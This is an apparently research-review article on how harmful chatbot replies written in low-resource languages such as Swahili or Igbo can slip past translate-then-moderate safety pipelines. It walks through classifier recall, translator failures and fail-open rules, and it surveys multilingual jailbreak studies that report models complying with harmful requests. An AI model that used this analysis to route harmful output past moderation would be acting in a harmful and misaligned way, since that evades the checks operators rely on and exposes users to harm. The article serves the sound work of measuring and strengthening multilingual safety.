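# Evading Output Moderation Through Languages That Translate Poorly into English

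## Checking a model's reply by translating it into English

Output moderation checks what a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, has written before the user sees it. These models can write in dozens of languages, but most software that recognises harmful text works best in English. Some moderation systems therefore use machine translation to turn non-English replies into English, a step called back-translation. An English safety classifier then labels the translation as safe or unsafe, which determines whether the user gets the reply. The translator and classifier together form a translate-then-moderate pipeline.

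This check can fail because the classifier evaluates only an English translation of the reply. If the translation loses what made the reply harmful, the classifier has nothing to flag, and the original goes to a reader who understands it. Getting a harmful reply past the check by changing its language or form is called output-side evasion.

### One reply, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chatbot in Swahili how to keep ugali, a stiff maize porridge, from going lumpy, and the model answers, "Chemsha maji kwanza, kisha ongeza unga kidogo kidogo huku ukikoroga." *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes a research system with three modules that would process this answer in sequence.

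The first module identifies the language, so that English text goes straight to the classifier and text in another language, such as Swahili, goes to the translator. The module also looks for text that mixes several languages, which the system then translates piece by piece. The detector may cover fewer languages than the translator. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages, labels them with a detector that can distinguish 160 languages, whereas *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a project to build a translator for the world's less-served languages, lists 204 language varieties. An operator who paired the two would have a translator for some languages that the detector could not identify. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluates how well the leading detectors work on ordinary web text, using a benchmark that spans 109 languages by Common Crawl's count.

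X-Guard's second module translates the text into English with mBART-50, an existing translation model that already covered Swahili. Upadhayay and Behzadan trained it further to handle 132 languages. A good translation of the example would be "Boil the water first, then add the flour little by little while stirring."

That English sentence goes to the third module, a language model with three billion parameters. It writes a short assessment, then the label "safe" or "unsafe", and for unsafe text a code for the kind of harm. Here the label should be "safe", and the operator's software shows the user the Swahili reply. Nobody reads the English version. An operator also needs a rule for whether to show replies that the pipeline could not check (failing open) or withhold them (failing closed), for example when the translator returns an empty string.

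X-Guard's third module is a guard model, a separate model trained to label requests or replies as safe or unsafe. A guard model can err by blocking the porridge advice, which annoys the user, or by labelling a harmful reply safe, which is a miss. Recall is the share of harmful replies that the check catches. If it catches 170 of 200 harmful replies, recall is 85 per cent and the other 30 are misses.

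The pipeline's recall depends on both the translator and the classifier. Let *t* be the share of harmful replies whose harmful meaning survives translation, *r* the classifier's recall on those, and *d* its recall on the rest. The recall of the whole pipeline is then *tr* + (1 − *t*)*d*. In a hypothetical example, a classifier catches 95 per cent of intact translations and 20 per cent of damaged ones. If the translator preserves the harmful meaning in 80 per cent of cases, the pipeline catches 80 per cent of harmful replies. If it preserves the meaning in only half, the pipeline catches 57.5 per cent with the same classifier. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced X-Guard's low scores in several languages to translation failures, and they list the translator among the system's limitations as an added point of failure.

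### Three meanings of back-translation

The term "back-translation" has other uses, two of which appear in related research. Translators use it for a quality check in which someone translates an English sentence into Swahili, has it translated back into English, and compares the result with the original. In moderation there is no English original to compare with, because the model wrote its reply in Swahili. The translation goes "back" only in the loose sense that English is the language of the safety tools.

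*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) describes the other use, which involves no foreign language. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. A model M answers a request S with a reply O. A second model then sees only O and infers a request S′ that could plausibly have led to it, and the system puts S′ to M. If M refuses S′, the user gets a refusal instead of O. Because the attacker did not write O, S′ should not contain the attacker's tricks of wording.

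From here on, back-translation means only the translation of a reply so that a classifier can check it.

### The other places where safety can act

A filter on replies is the last of three safeguards. A filter on requests can stop a question before the model sees it. Developers also use safety training to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard and moderation services such as OpenAI's can check both requests and replies.

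Language affects these safeguards separately because they do not all work on the same text. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT one question about concealing self-harm in four languages. The model's safety training worked in English and Chinese, but the answers in Thai and Swahili tended to be unsafe. The first safeguard failed in those two languages, though a filter on replies could still have blocked the answers. An input-side jailbreak changes the language or form of a request so that the model, or a filter on requests, fails to recognise it as harmful.

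A model's reply can be in a different language from the request, as when a user writes in English and asks for an answer in Swahili. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, varied the request language and the response language independently across ten models. Most earlier work on multilingual safety had varied only the request language.

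### Why operators translate

The case for translating is that developers need many examples already marked as harmful or harmless to train a classifier, and most of these are in English. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists the ToxiGen collection, which has 274,000 statements, all in English. It also lists the Jigsaw comment collection, which has about 160,000 English comments for training and includes six other languages only for evaluation. The survey calls English detectors "comparatively mature" and gives that as the reason translation pipelines can compete.

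Machine translation covers far more languages than labelled safety data does. When *No Language Left Behind* appeared, widely accessible systems handled around 130 languages, and the project aimed for 200. Researchers at Meta start from this mismatch in *Translate, then Detect* (2025). In 13 of 16 languages, translating the text before classifying it worked better than using classifiers that had no closely matched training data.

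A translation system can support a language without translating it well. Speakers of low-resource languages interviewed for *No Language Left Behind* complained of unreliable output, and one Bhojpuri speaker said that correcting a commercial system's translation took longer than translating by hand. The project's own test sentences come from news, children's books and travel guides (Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage), so a good score on them is weak evidence that a system can accurately translate threats, slurs or instructions for making a weapon.

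Deng and colleagues ran the models' replies through Google Translate before people labelled them, and defended this by calling the evaluation of safety "a relatively straightforward task that does not require high-quality translation". They have a point, since advice on cooking and advice on explosives remain distinguishable even in fairly clumsy English. They also report a kappa of 0.86 between human labellers and GPT-4 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect). That figure does not test their claim, because both judged the same translated text and neither could have seen harm that was lost in translation. Dan and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that translation can introduce or obscure toxic content and that operators should treat it as a design choice with consequences of its own.

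Alternatively, a multilingual classifier can check the reply in its original language. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) built one for 100 languages from XLM-R, a model pretrained on text in all of them. They grouped the languages into eight clusters by how similarly XLM-R represents them, trained the classifier on 13 languages spread across the clusters, and relied on the training carrying over to the rest. Most guard models support fewer languages. In Bansal and Mishra's comparison, Llama Guard 3 supports 8, PolyGuard 17 and DuoGuard 29. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) supports 46, including Swahili.

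Even these systems rely on machine translation, but they use it to create training data. Bansal and Mishra machine-translated an existing safety dataset into their non-English training languages, and their non-English tests are machine translations too. HaloGuard's developers also generated its multilingual examples by translation, with instructions to make each one read like a native speaker's message. Researchers call this translate-train, as opposed to translate-test, which translates each reply when it is checked. A classifier trained on translations may learn a stilted version of Swahili, but it reads the original words of the reply it is checking.

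### What counts as a low-resource language

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models and translators. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers that use the term, found limited consensus on what qualifies. Consensus is also limited among the studies relevant to moderation.

Deng and colleagues call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1 per cent of Common Crawl, medium-resource if it makes up 0.1 to 1 per cent, and low-resource if it makes up less. These shares depend on automatic language identification, which can make errors. Nawal and colleagues use the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) each language has in mC4, another collection of web text. English has 2,733 billion tokens, Chinese 39 billion, Hindi 24 billion, Swahili 1 billion and Igbo 0.09 billion. They call Chinese and Hindi higher-resource,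 although the drop from English to Chinese is proportionally steeper than the one from Chinese to Swahili. They also caution that the figures describe the public web rather than each model's training data, which is unknown.

*Translate, then Detect* counts documents in FineWeb-2, another web collection, and finds between 280,355 for Amharic and about 605 million for Russian. The collection's own paper, *FineWeb2* (2025), lists 699 million for Russian, so counts can differ even for the same corpus. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) uses a taxonomy based on both labelled and unlabelled data, which classes close to 94 per cent of the world's languages as low-resource. *No Language Left Behind* uses parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations. It classes a language as low-resource if it has fewer than a million public pairs, counting pairs with any other language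 in the set, and 150 languages meet that definition.

Different studies can therefore put the same language in different categories. A dash in the table marks a language that the study did not use or group.

| Study | Basis of the grouping | Swahili | Thai | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Share of Common Crawl | Low | Medium | Low |
| Nawal and colleagues | Tokens in mC4 | Low | – | – |
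| *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* | Labelled and unlabelled data | – | Medium | Medium |
| *No Language Left Behind* | Public sentence pairs | High | High | High |
| Bansal and Mishra | Choice of training and test languages | High | Low | – |

Studies may disagree about which languages are "low-resource", so it is safer to compare their results language by language. The amount of text available in a language also doesn't indicate the text's quality or variety. According to *Lost in Translation* (2023), web text in less-resourced languages is more often pornographic, nonsensical or not language at all, and the clean remainder often comes from Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary proceedings.

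The difference between these measures matters for a translate-then-moderate pipeline. The amount of web text in a language mainly affects how well a model can write it, while the number of sentence pairs mainly affects how well a translator can turn it into English. Swahili has little web text but many sentence pairs.

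## What an evasion through the reply has to achieve

Getting a harmful reply past the check is only part of an output-side evasion. The model has to write the reply in the first place, the reply has to be worth having, and someone has to understand it. The evasion rests on four premises:

1. Compliance: the model answers the harmful request.
2. Usability: the answer is specific, correct and coherent enough to help with that request.
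3. Miss: the check labels the answer safe, or the operator shows it without a verdict.
4. Recovery: the recipient can work out what the answer means.

If all four conditions hold, harmful help has reached someone who can use it. A defender needs to prevent only one of them. Compliance fails if the model refuses, and usability fails if the answer is vague or muddled. An accurate translation followed by a competent classifier prevents the miss. Recovery fails if the recipient can read the reply no better than the moderator can, which happens more often than one might expect.

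### Answers that are not worth having

Many early jailbreak studies counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) objected that a jailbreak succeeds only if the model is both willing and able to help. They score a refusal as zero and any other answer as the average of two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing. They also tried to reproduce the 43 per cent success rate that *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* had reported for requests in Scots Gaelic, but the answers they got were generally vacuous or incoherent.

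Nawal and colleagues examined what kinds of answers were labelled "non-harmful". In one of their set-ups, a model received an English request and a web page in another language, and had to answer in the page's language. An automated judge then sorted a sample of the non-harmful answers. Some were real refusals. Others were what the researchers call language deflection, where the model declined because of the language. Others were unusable because they were too generic, mistaken or incoherent to help.

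For four small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 17.9 per cent of the sampled answers in Igbo and Swahili were refusals and 79.2 per cent were deflections or unusable answers. In Chinese and Hindi, 40.0 per cent were refusals and 51.5 per cent were deflections or unusable. For four commercial models, refusals made up between 76.6 and 90.9 per cent of the non-harmful answers, depending on the language. No human checked the sorting, and some generic answers may have been deliberate caution. If generic answers do not count as failures, the 79.2 per cent falls to 62.5. Even so, much of the small models' apparent safety in Igbo and Swahili comes from their inability to write usable answers, and an operator would lose that protection by switching to a model that writes the languages well.

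Compliant answers can also be less harmful outside English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small models with translated role-play jailbreaks and scored the harmfulness of their answers out of 100. Excluding refusals, Llama-3.1-8B scored 73 in English and 51 in other languages, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 73 and 55. Some of that gap may come from the 768-token limit on each answer, which cut off more answers in the many scripts that need more tokens than English to express the same thing.

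That experiment changed the language of the request. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of jailbreaks in Indian languages, is more relevant to the reply. When the researchers required the model to answer in English, the average success rate rose from 68.89 to 82.22 per cent. The averages do not separate the model's willingness to answer from its ability to do so, but they suggest that an attacker may succeed less often when the reply is not in English.

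Jailbreaks seem to reduce performance less in stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7 per cent at its highest thinking setting.

### Who can read more than the moderator

Classifiers miss some harmful content in English too, so an attacker's reason to switch languages is that meaning gets lost in translation. But that loss affects everyone who relies on the translation. A recipient who uses the moderator's own translator gets the same English text as the moderator, with the same content missing.

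The evasion therefore needs a recipient who understands the reply better than the moderator does. The recipient could speak the language, have a better translator, or know the code the model wrote in. Theorists have proved that no text filter can catch everything if the code is strong enough.

A user who speaks both English and Swahili can ask in English, which the model probably understands best, request the answer in Swahili and read it unaided. If the English translation keeps the topic but weakens or drops what made the reply harmful, this user still has the original. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* puts the number of people who speak low-resource languages at around 1.2 billion, though presumably few of them want harmful text from a chatbot. Someone who wants hateful posts for a Swahili-speaking audience can also publish them without understanding Swahili.

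Writing a request in one language may not be enough to evade output moderation if the model replies in another. *IndicSafeEval* gives an example in which a request in Punjabi drew a reply in Telugu.

A user who speaks only English gains very little from choosing Swahili if they read the reply through the same public translator that the moderator uses, much as *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* used a public translator to read GPT-4's replies. If the translator turns a threat into a mild complaint, the user reads a mild complaint. If it drops a step from a set of instructions, the user lacks that step.

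Users still have some advantages over the moderator. They know what they asked, so they may guess the meaning of a softened sentence that looks harmless to a classifier reading only the reply. An exchange classifier reduces this advantage because it reads the reply together with the request that produced it. Users can also translate a doubtful phrase several ways, or ask the model what it meant. The moderator's translator may also be worse than the user's, because an operator who has to translate every reply has a reason to pick a cheap, fast one.

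One translator can also outperform another because it refuses less often. *Translate, then Detect* reports that language models with safety training sometimes refuse to translate toxic text, which it calls translator refusal. Further training on translation removed the refusals in the languages tested. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) reports the same problem and adds that conventional services, such as Google Cloud's, typically translate such text. The researchers therefore used Google's service for all the unsafe examples in their training data. A moderator whose translator refuses may be unable to read a reply that any user with a conventional translator can read.

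### Speakers who are not trying to evade anything

A Swahili speaker who writes to a chatbot in Swahili and gets an answer in Swahili can read whatever the check misses. They satisfy the recovery premise without trying, but they have not evaded anything. Deng and colleagues distinguish unintentional cases from intentional ones. In the unintentional scenario, users ask in their own language and happen to get past the model's safety training. In the intentional one, malicious users combine a non-English request with an instruction designed to break that training.

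To compare the unintentional and intentional scenarios, they had native speakers translate 315 harmful English requests into nine languages. They sent the translated requests alone for the unintentional scenario, and added an English jailbreak instruction from a public website for the intentional one. The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4 labelled unsafe.

| Model (2023 versions) | English, request only | Nine other languages, request only | Nine other languages, with jailbreak instruction |
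|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.63 | 10.19 | 80.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.95 | 5.96 | 40.71 |

The averages combine languages with very different unsafe rates. Without the jailbreak instruction, ChatGPT's rate was 28.25 per cent in Bengali but 7.94 per cent in Swahili, although the study classes both as low-resource.

"Unintentional" is a loose name for this scenario, because the requests came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and from a collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers. The 28.25 per cent therefore describes Bengali speakers who ask for something harmful. The scenario fits a person in distress who asks about self-harm well. It does not cover someone who asks an innocent medical question and receives dangerous advice, and the experiment gives no estimate for such cases.

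GPT-4 also judged only English translations of the replies, so a Bengali speaker may have seen more harmful content than these rates suggest, or less where the translation added harm that wasn't in the original.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) later repeated both scenarios on three other models, in the same nine languages but with a different set of harmful requests, and the results were less alarming. Without a jailbreak instruction, the harmfulness scores were "not high to begin with". This kind of exposure seems to depend heavily on the model.

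The usability premise applies differently to ordinary speakers. An attacker who wants instructions gains nothing from a wrong answer, but a wrong answer about an overdose can injure someone who trusts it, and an insult can hurt without being accurate. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) distinguishes what a model will generate from what a moderator will flag, but notes that both depend on recognising harm in the language being used. If both recognise harm poorly in a speaker's language, that speaker can lose the protection of the model's refusals and the moderator's flags at the same time.

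### Replies that the check cannot read

The recall formula given earlier, *tr* + (1 − *t*)*d*, treats all damaged translations alike. It helps to separate those that the classifier can still read from those that leave it with nothing to judge. Let *a* be the share of harmful replies that the translator renders faithfully, *b* the share that it softens, and *c* the share that it refuses or garbles. If the classifier catches a fraction *r* of the faithful translations and *s* of the softened ones, then

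recall when failing open = *ar* + *bs*

recall when failing closed = *ar* + *bs* + *c*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the translator renders 80 per cent of harmful replies faithfully, softens 12 per cent and refuses or garbles 8 per cent. The classifier catches 95 per cent of the faithful translations and 40 per cent of the softened ones. Out of 100 harmful replies:

| Translation | Replies | Caught by the classifier | Shown when failing open | Shown when failing closed |
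|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 80 | 76 | 4 | 4 |
| Softened | 12 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Refused or garbled | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80.8 | 19.2 | 11.2 |

Recall is 80.8 per cent when the check fails open and 88.8 per cent when it fails closed. The whole difference comes from the 8 replies that the check could not read. Failing closed does not help catch the softened replies, because a softened translation is good English and gives the software no sign of an error.

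Operators handle filter failures differently. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a 2024 documentation page for its Azure OpenAI service, if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes and the reply arrives unfiltered. The service attaches an error message, so a developer who checks for it can withhold the reply. TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI models, lets its customers decide whether an error in the safety check should block the text. These rules cover outages and timeouts, which are easy to detect, but a filter that runs normally on a language it handles badly raises no error. Microsoft's documentation for its content filter lists eight languages in which the company trained and tested its main text filters, and warns that quality "might vary" in others.

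Translator refusals can fall between the two cases. A language model that refuses to translate usually returns a polite refusal in English. Unless the operator's software recognises it as a refusal, the text passes to the classifier, which is likely to label it safe. The system then fails open even if the operator meant it to fail closed. In the example, if the software recognised only half of the 8 unread replies as unread, recall would be 84.8 per cent instead of 88.8.

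Failing closed also withholds harmless replies that the translator cannot handle, and speakers of poorly translated languages bear most of that cost.

The table also shows how much the recipient matters. If the original replies are sound, a Swahili speaker can read all 19.2 replies that get through when the system fails open. A user with the moderator's translator gets a faithful version of only 4, plus whatever they can guess from the softened ones. A classifier with the same 95 per cent recall would have missed 5 if the model had answered in English, so by this count the user with the translator does slightly worse by changing the language.

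### Why the steps are not independent

The chance that a harmful request ends in a successful evasion is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. Writing *C* for compliance, *U* for usability, *M* for a miss and *R* for recovery:

P(success) = P(*C*) × P(*U* | *C*) × P(*M* | *C*, *U*) × P(*R* | *C*, *U*, *M*)

The vertical bar means "given", so the third factor is the chance that the check misses a reply given that the model complied and the reply is usable. Multiplying a compliance rate from one study by a miss rate from another works only if the rates describe the same replies.

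Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured a version of the second factor. They made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers, applied jailbreaks, and counted how many of the resulting answers were correct. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that a jailbreak destroys. All the jailbreaks got past the refusals in mathematics, but the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92 per cent, so a high compliance rate is weak evidence that the answers are usable.

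A jailbreak that makes a model more willing to answer can also make it less able to answer well. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model its developers had trained not to refuse. Since Dolphin was already willing to answer, any drop in the quality of its answers had to come from lost ability. The jailbreaks that most increased other models' willingness to answer tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin.

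One factor can also fall while the product rises. In Nawal and colleagues' experiments with translated requests, the small models gave harmful answers in a smaller share of the cases where they agreed to fetch a web page. But they agreed so much more often that the share of all requests ending in harm still rose in Hindi, Swahili and Haitian Creole.

For a check on replies, garbled answers cause the worst distortion because they are easy for the check to miss and useless to the reader. In another invented example, a model receives 100 harmful requests and complies with 50, writing 30 usable replies and 20 garbled ones. The check lets through 6 of the usable replies and 16 of the garbled ones, because an English classifier flags little in nonsense. For a Swahili speaker who can read every reply, the evasion succeeds 6 times in 100.

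Measuring each step separately and multiplying the rates would overstate the attacker's success. The model complies half the time, 60 per cent of its replies are usable, and the check lets through 22 of the 50, or 44 per cent. Multiplying these gives 13.2 successes in 100, more than twice the true number. The check does let through 44 per cent of the replies, but most of those are worthless to an attacker.

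Whether a user can recover a reply's meaning also depends on whether the classifier missed it. In the earlier table, the shared translator renders 80 per cent of harmful replies faithfully, but the classifier catches most of those. When the system fails open, only 4 of the 19.2 replies that get through were translated faithfully, about 21 per cent. A user who relies on the same translator would therefore recover about 21 per cent of the 6 usable replies that got through here, or roughly one success in 100 requests. Incorrectly using the 80 per cent rate would give nearly five. To avoid these errors, researchers have to follow the same replies through all four steps and measure the miss rate only on replies that a competent reader could use.

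## Whether models comply more when told to answer in another language

An attacker who wants a reply in Swahili has to ask the model for one. That instruction might make the model more willing to help with a harmful request, or less able to, and studies that vary only the request language cannot show which. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, point out that benchmarks usually translate every part of a request at once. If the answer is harmful, the cause could be that the model was reading a foreign language or that it was writing one.

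Models do not always reply in the language of the request. When Nawal and colleagues translated requests into Igbo and Swahili, four small open models answered in English 71.0 per cent of the time. For Chinese and Hindi requests, the figure was 54.5 per cent. Four commercial models answered in English less often, 21.7 per cent of the time for Igbo and Swahili and 5.8 per cent for Chinese and Hindi. A test of a small model in Igbo may therefore mostly measure its replies in English.

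### Harmful answers and irrelevant answers

A model that writes a language badly may also produce replies that are neither harmful nor refusals. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) used two rates to account for this in *The Language Barrier*. They translated harmful requests into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back into English. GPT-4 then labelled each reply harmful if the model had gone along with the request, harmless if it had recognised the malicious intent and refused, or irrelevant if the reply was nonsensical or missed what the request was about.

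harmful rate = harmful ÷ (harmful + harmless)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant ÷ all replies

In Chinese, the harmful rate was 0 per cent and the following rate was 100 per cent. In Igbo, they were 38 per cent and 72 per cent. The harmful rate excludes irrelevant replies, so multiplying it by the following rate gives the share of all replies that were harmful, about 27 per cent for Igbo.

Either rate alone can mislead. Shen and colleagues also compared the base version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with the chat version, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. In five low-resource languages, the chat version had a lower harmful rate than the base version (57.0 per cent against 80.4) but a higher following rate (36.8 per cent against 24.8). Multiplying these averages suggests that roughly a fifth of each version's replies were harmful, because the chat version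 refused more of the requests it understood but also understood more requests.

### Changing only the language of the reply

Nawal and colleagues took 296 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard collection of things a model should not help with, and paired each with a web page that directly assists with it. The user asks for help and supplies the page's address. The model may decline to fetch the page because the request looks harmful. If it fetches the page, it receives a stored copy and writes an answer. GPT-4o scores that answer from 1, for declining or steering towards safe use, to 5, for carrying out the harmful instruction in full. A score of 3 or more counts as harmful.

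In this set-up, the researchers can change the languages of the request, the page and the reply separately. To test the effect of the reply's language, they kept the request in English and translated the page into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. They ran each request under two instructions, to answer only in English or only in the page's language. They tested ten models: four small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two larger open models with 27 and 31 billion, and four commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1).

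For a response language *L*, let HR(*L*) be the share of answers that are harmful, counting only cases where the model fetched the page and GPT-4o could score the answer. The response-side loss is then

loss(*L*) = HR(*L*) − HR(English)

A positive loss means that answers in *L* were more often harmful than answers in English.

The simplest way to calculate the loss is to compare all the scored answers under each instruction. For the commercial models, harm rises from 43.5 per cent to 57.4, a loss of 13.9 points. But the model sees the language instruction before it decides whether to fetch the page, so the instruction can change which requests get an answer. The researchers also compared only cases where the same model fetched the page for the same behaviour, and received a score, under both instructions. On those 1,448 pairs, harm rises from 50.3 per cent to 57.4, a loss of 7.1 points.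 About half of the 13.9-point loss therefore came from a change in the mix of requests.

The pairs don't show that the commercial models answered less often when they had to use the page's language, which an attacker would notice. They produced 1,602 scored answers under that instruction and 1,914 under the English one, out of 4,736 attempts each. As a share of all attempts, harmful answers therefore rose only from about 17.6 per cent to 19.4. This count excludes any harm in replies that the models wrote without fetching the page.

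### Where harm rose and where it fell

The paired results differ by model type and language. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o scored as harmful, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for each change.

| Models | Page language | Pairs | Told to use English | Told to use the page's language | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Chinese, Hindi | 757 | 51.9 | 64.2 | +12.3 (9.2 to 15.5) |
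| Commercial | Igbo, Swahili | 691 | 48.5 | 49.9 | +1.4 (−2.2 to 5.1) |
| Open, 27–31B | Chinese, Hindi | 320 | 53.8 | 66.3 | +12.5 (7.1 to 17.9) |
| Open, 27–31B | Igbo, Swahili | 260 | 60.0 | 59.2 | −0.8 (−4.7 to 3.1) |
| Open, 3–14B | Chinese, Hindi | 548 | 81.4 | 79.6 | −1.8 (−5.2 to 1.6) |
| Open, 3–14B | Igbo, Swahili | 543 | 78.6 | 65.4 | −13.3 (−18.0 to −8.4) |

The rise for the commercial models in Chinese and Hindi is the best supported of these results. Across all four languages, the commercial models' rise stays between 5.9 and 9.6 points whichever model the researchers leave out. A second judge, GPT-5.5, found a smaller rise on the same pairs, from 48.7 to 54.1 per cent, and the rise also remained when GPT-4o scored English translations of the foreign-language answers. When the researchers translated the page but gave no instruction about the reply, the commercial models kept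 answering almost entirely in English and their average harm rate fell by 3.1 points, so the foreign page does not explain the rise by itself.

Three of the other figures depend heavily on a single model. GPT-4.1's harm rate fell by 21.7 points in Swahili, and without GPT-4.1 the commercial models' rise in Igbo and Swahili is 9.2 points instead of 1.4. Among the larger open models, Qwen-3.5-27B in Chinese accounts for 70 per cent of the rise in Chinese and Hindi. Without Qwen-2.5-3B, the small models' fall of 13.3 points in Igbo and Swahili becomes a rise of 1.7 that could easily be chance, so this table is weak evidence that small models in general become safer when they have to answer in Igbo.

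An increase in harmful answers also does not always mean fewer refusals. The researchers sorted the commercial models' non-harmful answers by type and calculated refusals as a share of all the paired answers.

| Page language | Refusals when told to use English (%) | Refusals when told to use the page's language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 35.6 | 27.8 |
| Hindi | 36.6 | 26.6 |
| Igbo | 31.3 | 38.6 |
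| Swahili | 30.6 | 48.3 |

The models refused less in Chinese and Hindi but much more in Swahili. In Igbo they also refused more, even though GPT-4o scored more of their answers as harmful. Refusals and harmful answers can both increase when fewer answers are neither.

Switching from English to the page's language turned 183 non-harmful answers into harmful ones and 80 harmful answers into non-harmful ones, a net increase of 103 harmful answers. Of the 183, 95 (52 per cent) had been refusals in English. Fewer refusals accounted for 36 of the net increase. Another 36 came from cases where the model, when told to use English, had declined because of the language, for instance because it said it could not read the page. Answering in these cases makes a model more useful to an attacker, but it doesn't mean that the model's safety training has weakened.

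### Why a low harm rate need not mean safety

GPT-4o's scoring counts both firm refusals and gibberish as non-harmful, so Nawal and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini sort a sample of the non-harmful answers into refusals, language deflections and unusable answers. This judge was given the request, the page and the language the answer was supposed to be in, but not the name of the model that wrote it. It could also label an answer partly or fully harmful, contradicting GPT-4o's score. The table gives the results for each language as percentages of the non-harmful answers given when models were told to use the page's language.

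| Models | Language | Refusal | Language deflection | Unusable | Partly or fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 3–14B | Chinese | 50.5 | 8.4 | 28.4 | 12.6 |
| Open, 3–14B | Hindi | 30.5 | 25.7 | 39.0 | 4.8 |
| Open, 3–14B | Igbo | 8.9 | 19.3 | 69.6 | 2.2 |
| Open, 3–14B | Swahili | 25.0 | 16.9 | 54.7 | 3.5 |
| Commercial | Chinese | 76.6 | 5.8 | 11.7 | 5.8 |
| Commercial | Hindi | 77.9 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
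| Commercial | Igbo | 81.3 | 9.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Commercial | Swahili | 90.9 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

Refusals made up less than a tenth of the small models' non-harmful answers in Igbo. In Igbo and Swahili together, the most common kind of unusable answer was garbled text (35.2 per cent of the sample), followed by generic answers (16.6 per cent) and misunderstandings (9.4 per cent).

The labels for Gemma-4-31B, one of the larger open models, give reason to be cautious about automated judges. GPT-5.4 mini flagged partly or fully harmful content in about half of the 75 Gemma answers that GPT-4o had labelled non-harmful. Native speakers agreed with GPT-4o's scoring on 78 to 85 per cent of the answers they checked in English, Chinese and Hindi, but no native speakers checked its scoring in Igbo or Swahili.

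A separate test with translated requests suggests why the small models' harm rates fall. Their average harm rate was 64.3 per cent in English and 52.7 per cent in four lower-resource languages. The estimated share of refusals fell only slightly, from 25.7 to 24.1 per cent, while unusable answers rose from 8.2 to 22.0 per cent. The researchers also asked the models to summarise each request in English, to check whether they had understood it. The small models identified the goal of 99.2 per cent of the English requests but only 10.0 per cent of the Igbo ones.

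They then compared harm on requests that the models had and had not understood, excluding requests for copyrighted text. On the understood requests, harm was 67.9 per cent in English and 71.0 per cent in the lower-resource language. On those they had not understood, it fell from 63.8 per cent in English to 53.7 per cent. Misunderstanding is the obvious explanation for the fall, though the correlation doesn't prove it. If it is the cause, a model's harm rate could rise simply because the model got better at the language.

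*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern and calls it "safety-by-failure". In *MSTS* (2025), a safety test for models that read images as well as text, 47.8 per cent of one model's answers outside English were "safe by accident", compared with 5.0 per cent in English. The same model also gave more unsafe answers outside English, 7.5 per cent compared with 3.0 per cent.

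Unusable answers can also inflate success rates when a study counts them as successful attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into four low-resource languages and tested them on three small or old models. Searching the replies for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0 per cent. The rate was 2.7 per cent under a judge that also checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. The researchers read one model's 50 final replies and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

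### Other tests of the response language

*IndicSafeEval* kept the request in Punjabi and found more harm when the model had to answer in English, which seems to contradict the commercial models' results in Chinese and Hindi. But the comparison was with replies in whatever language the model chose, and it covered only requests about illegal activity. The researchers suspect that weak Punjabi explains some of the apparent safety. If so, the result would be closer to the small models' fall in Igbo and Swahili.

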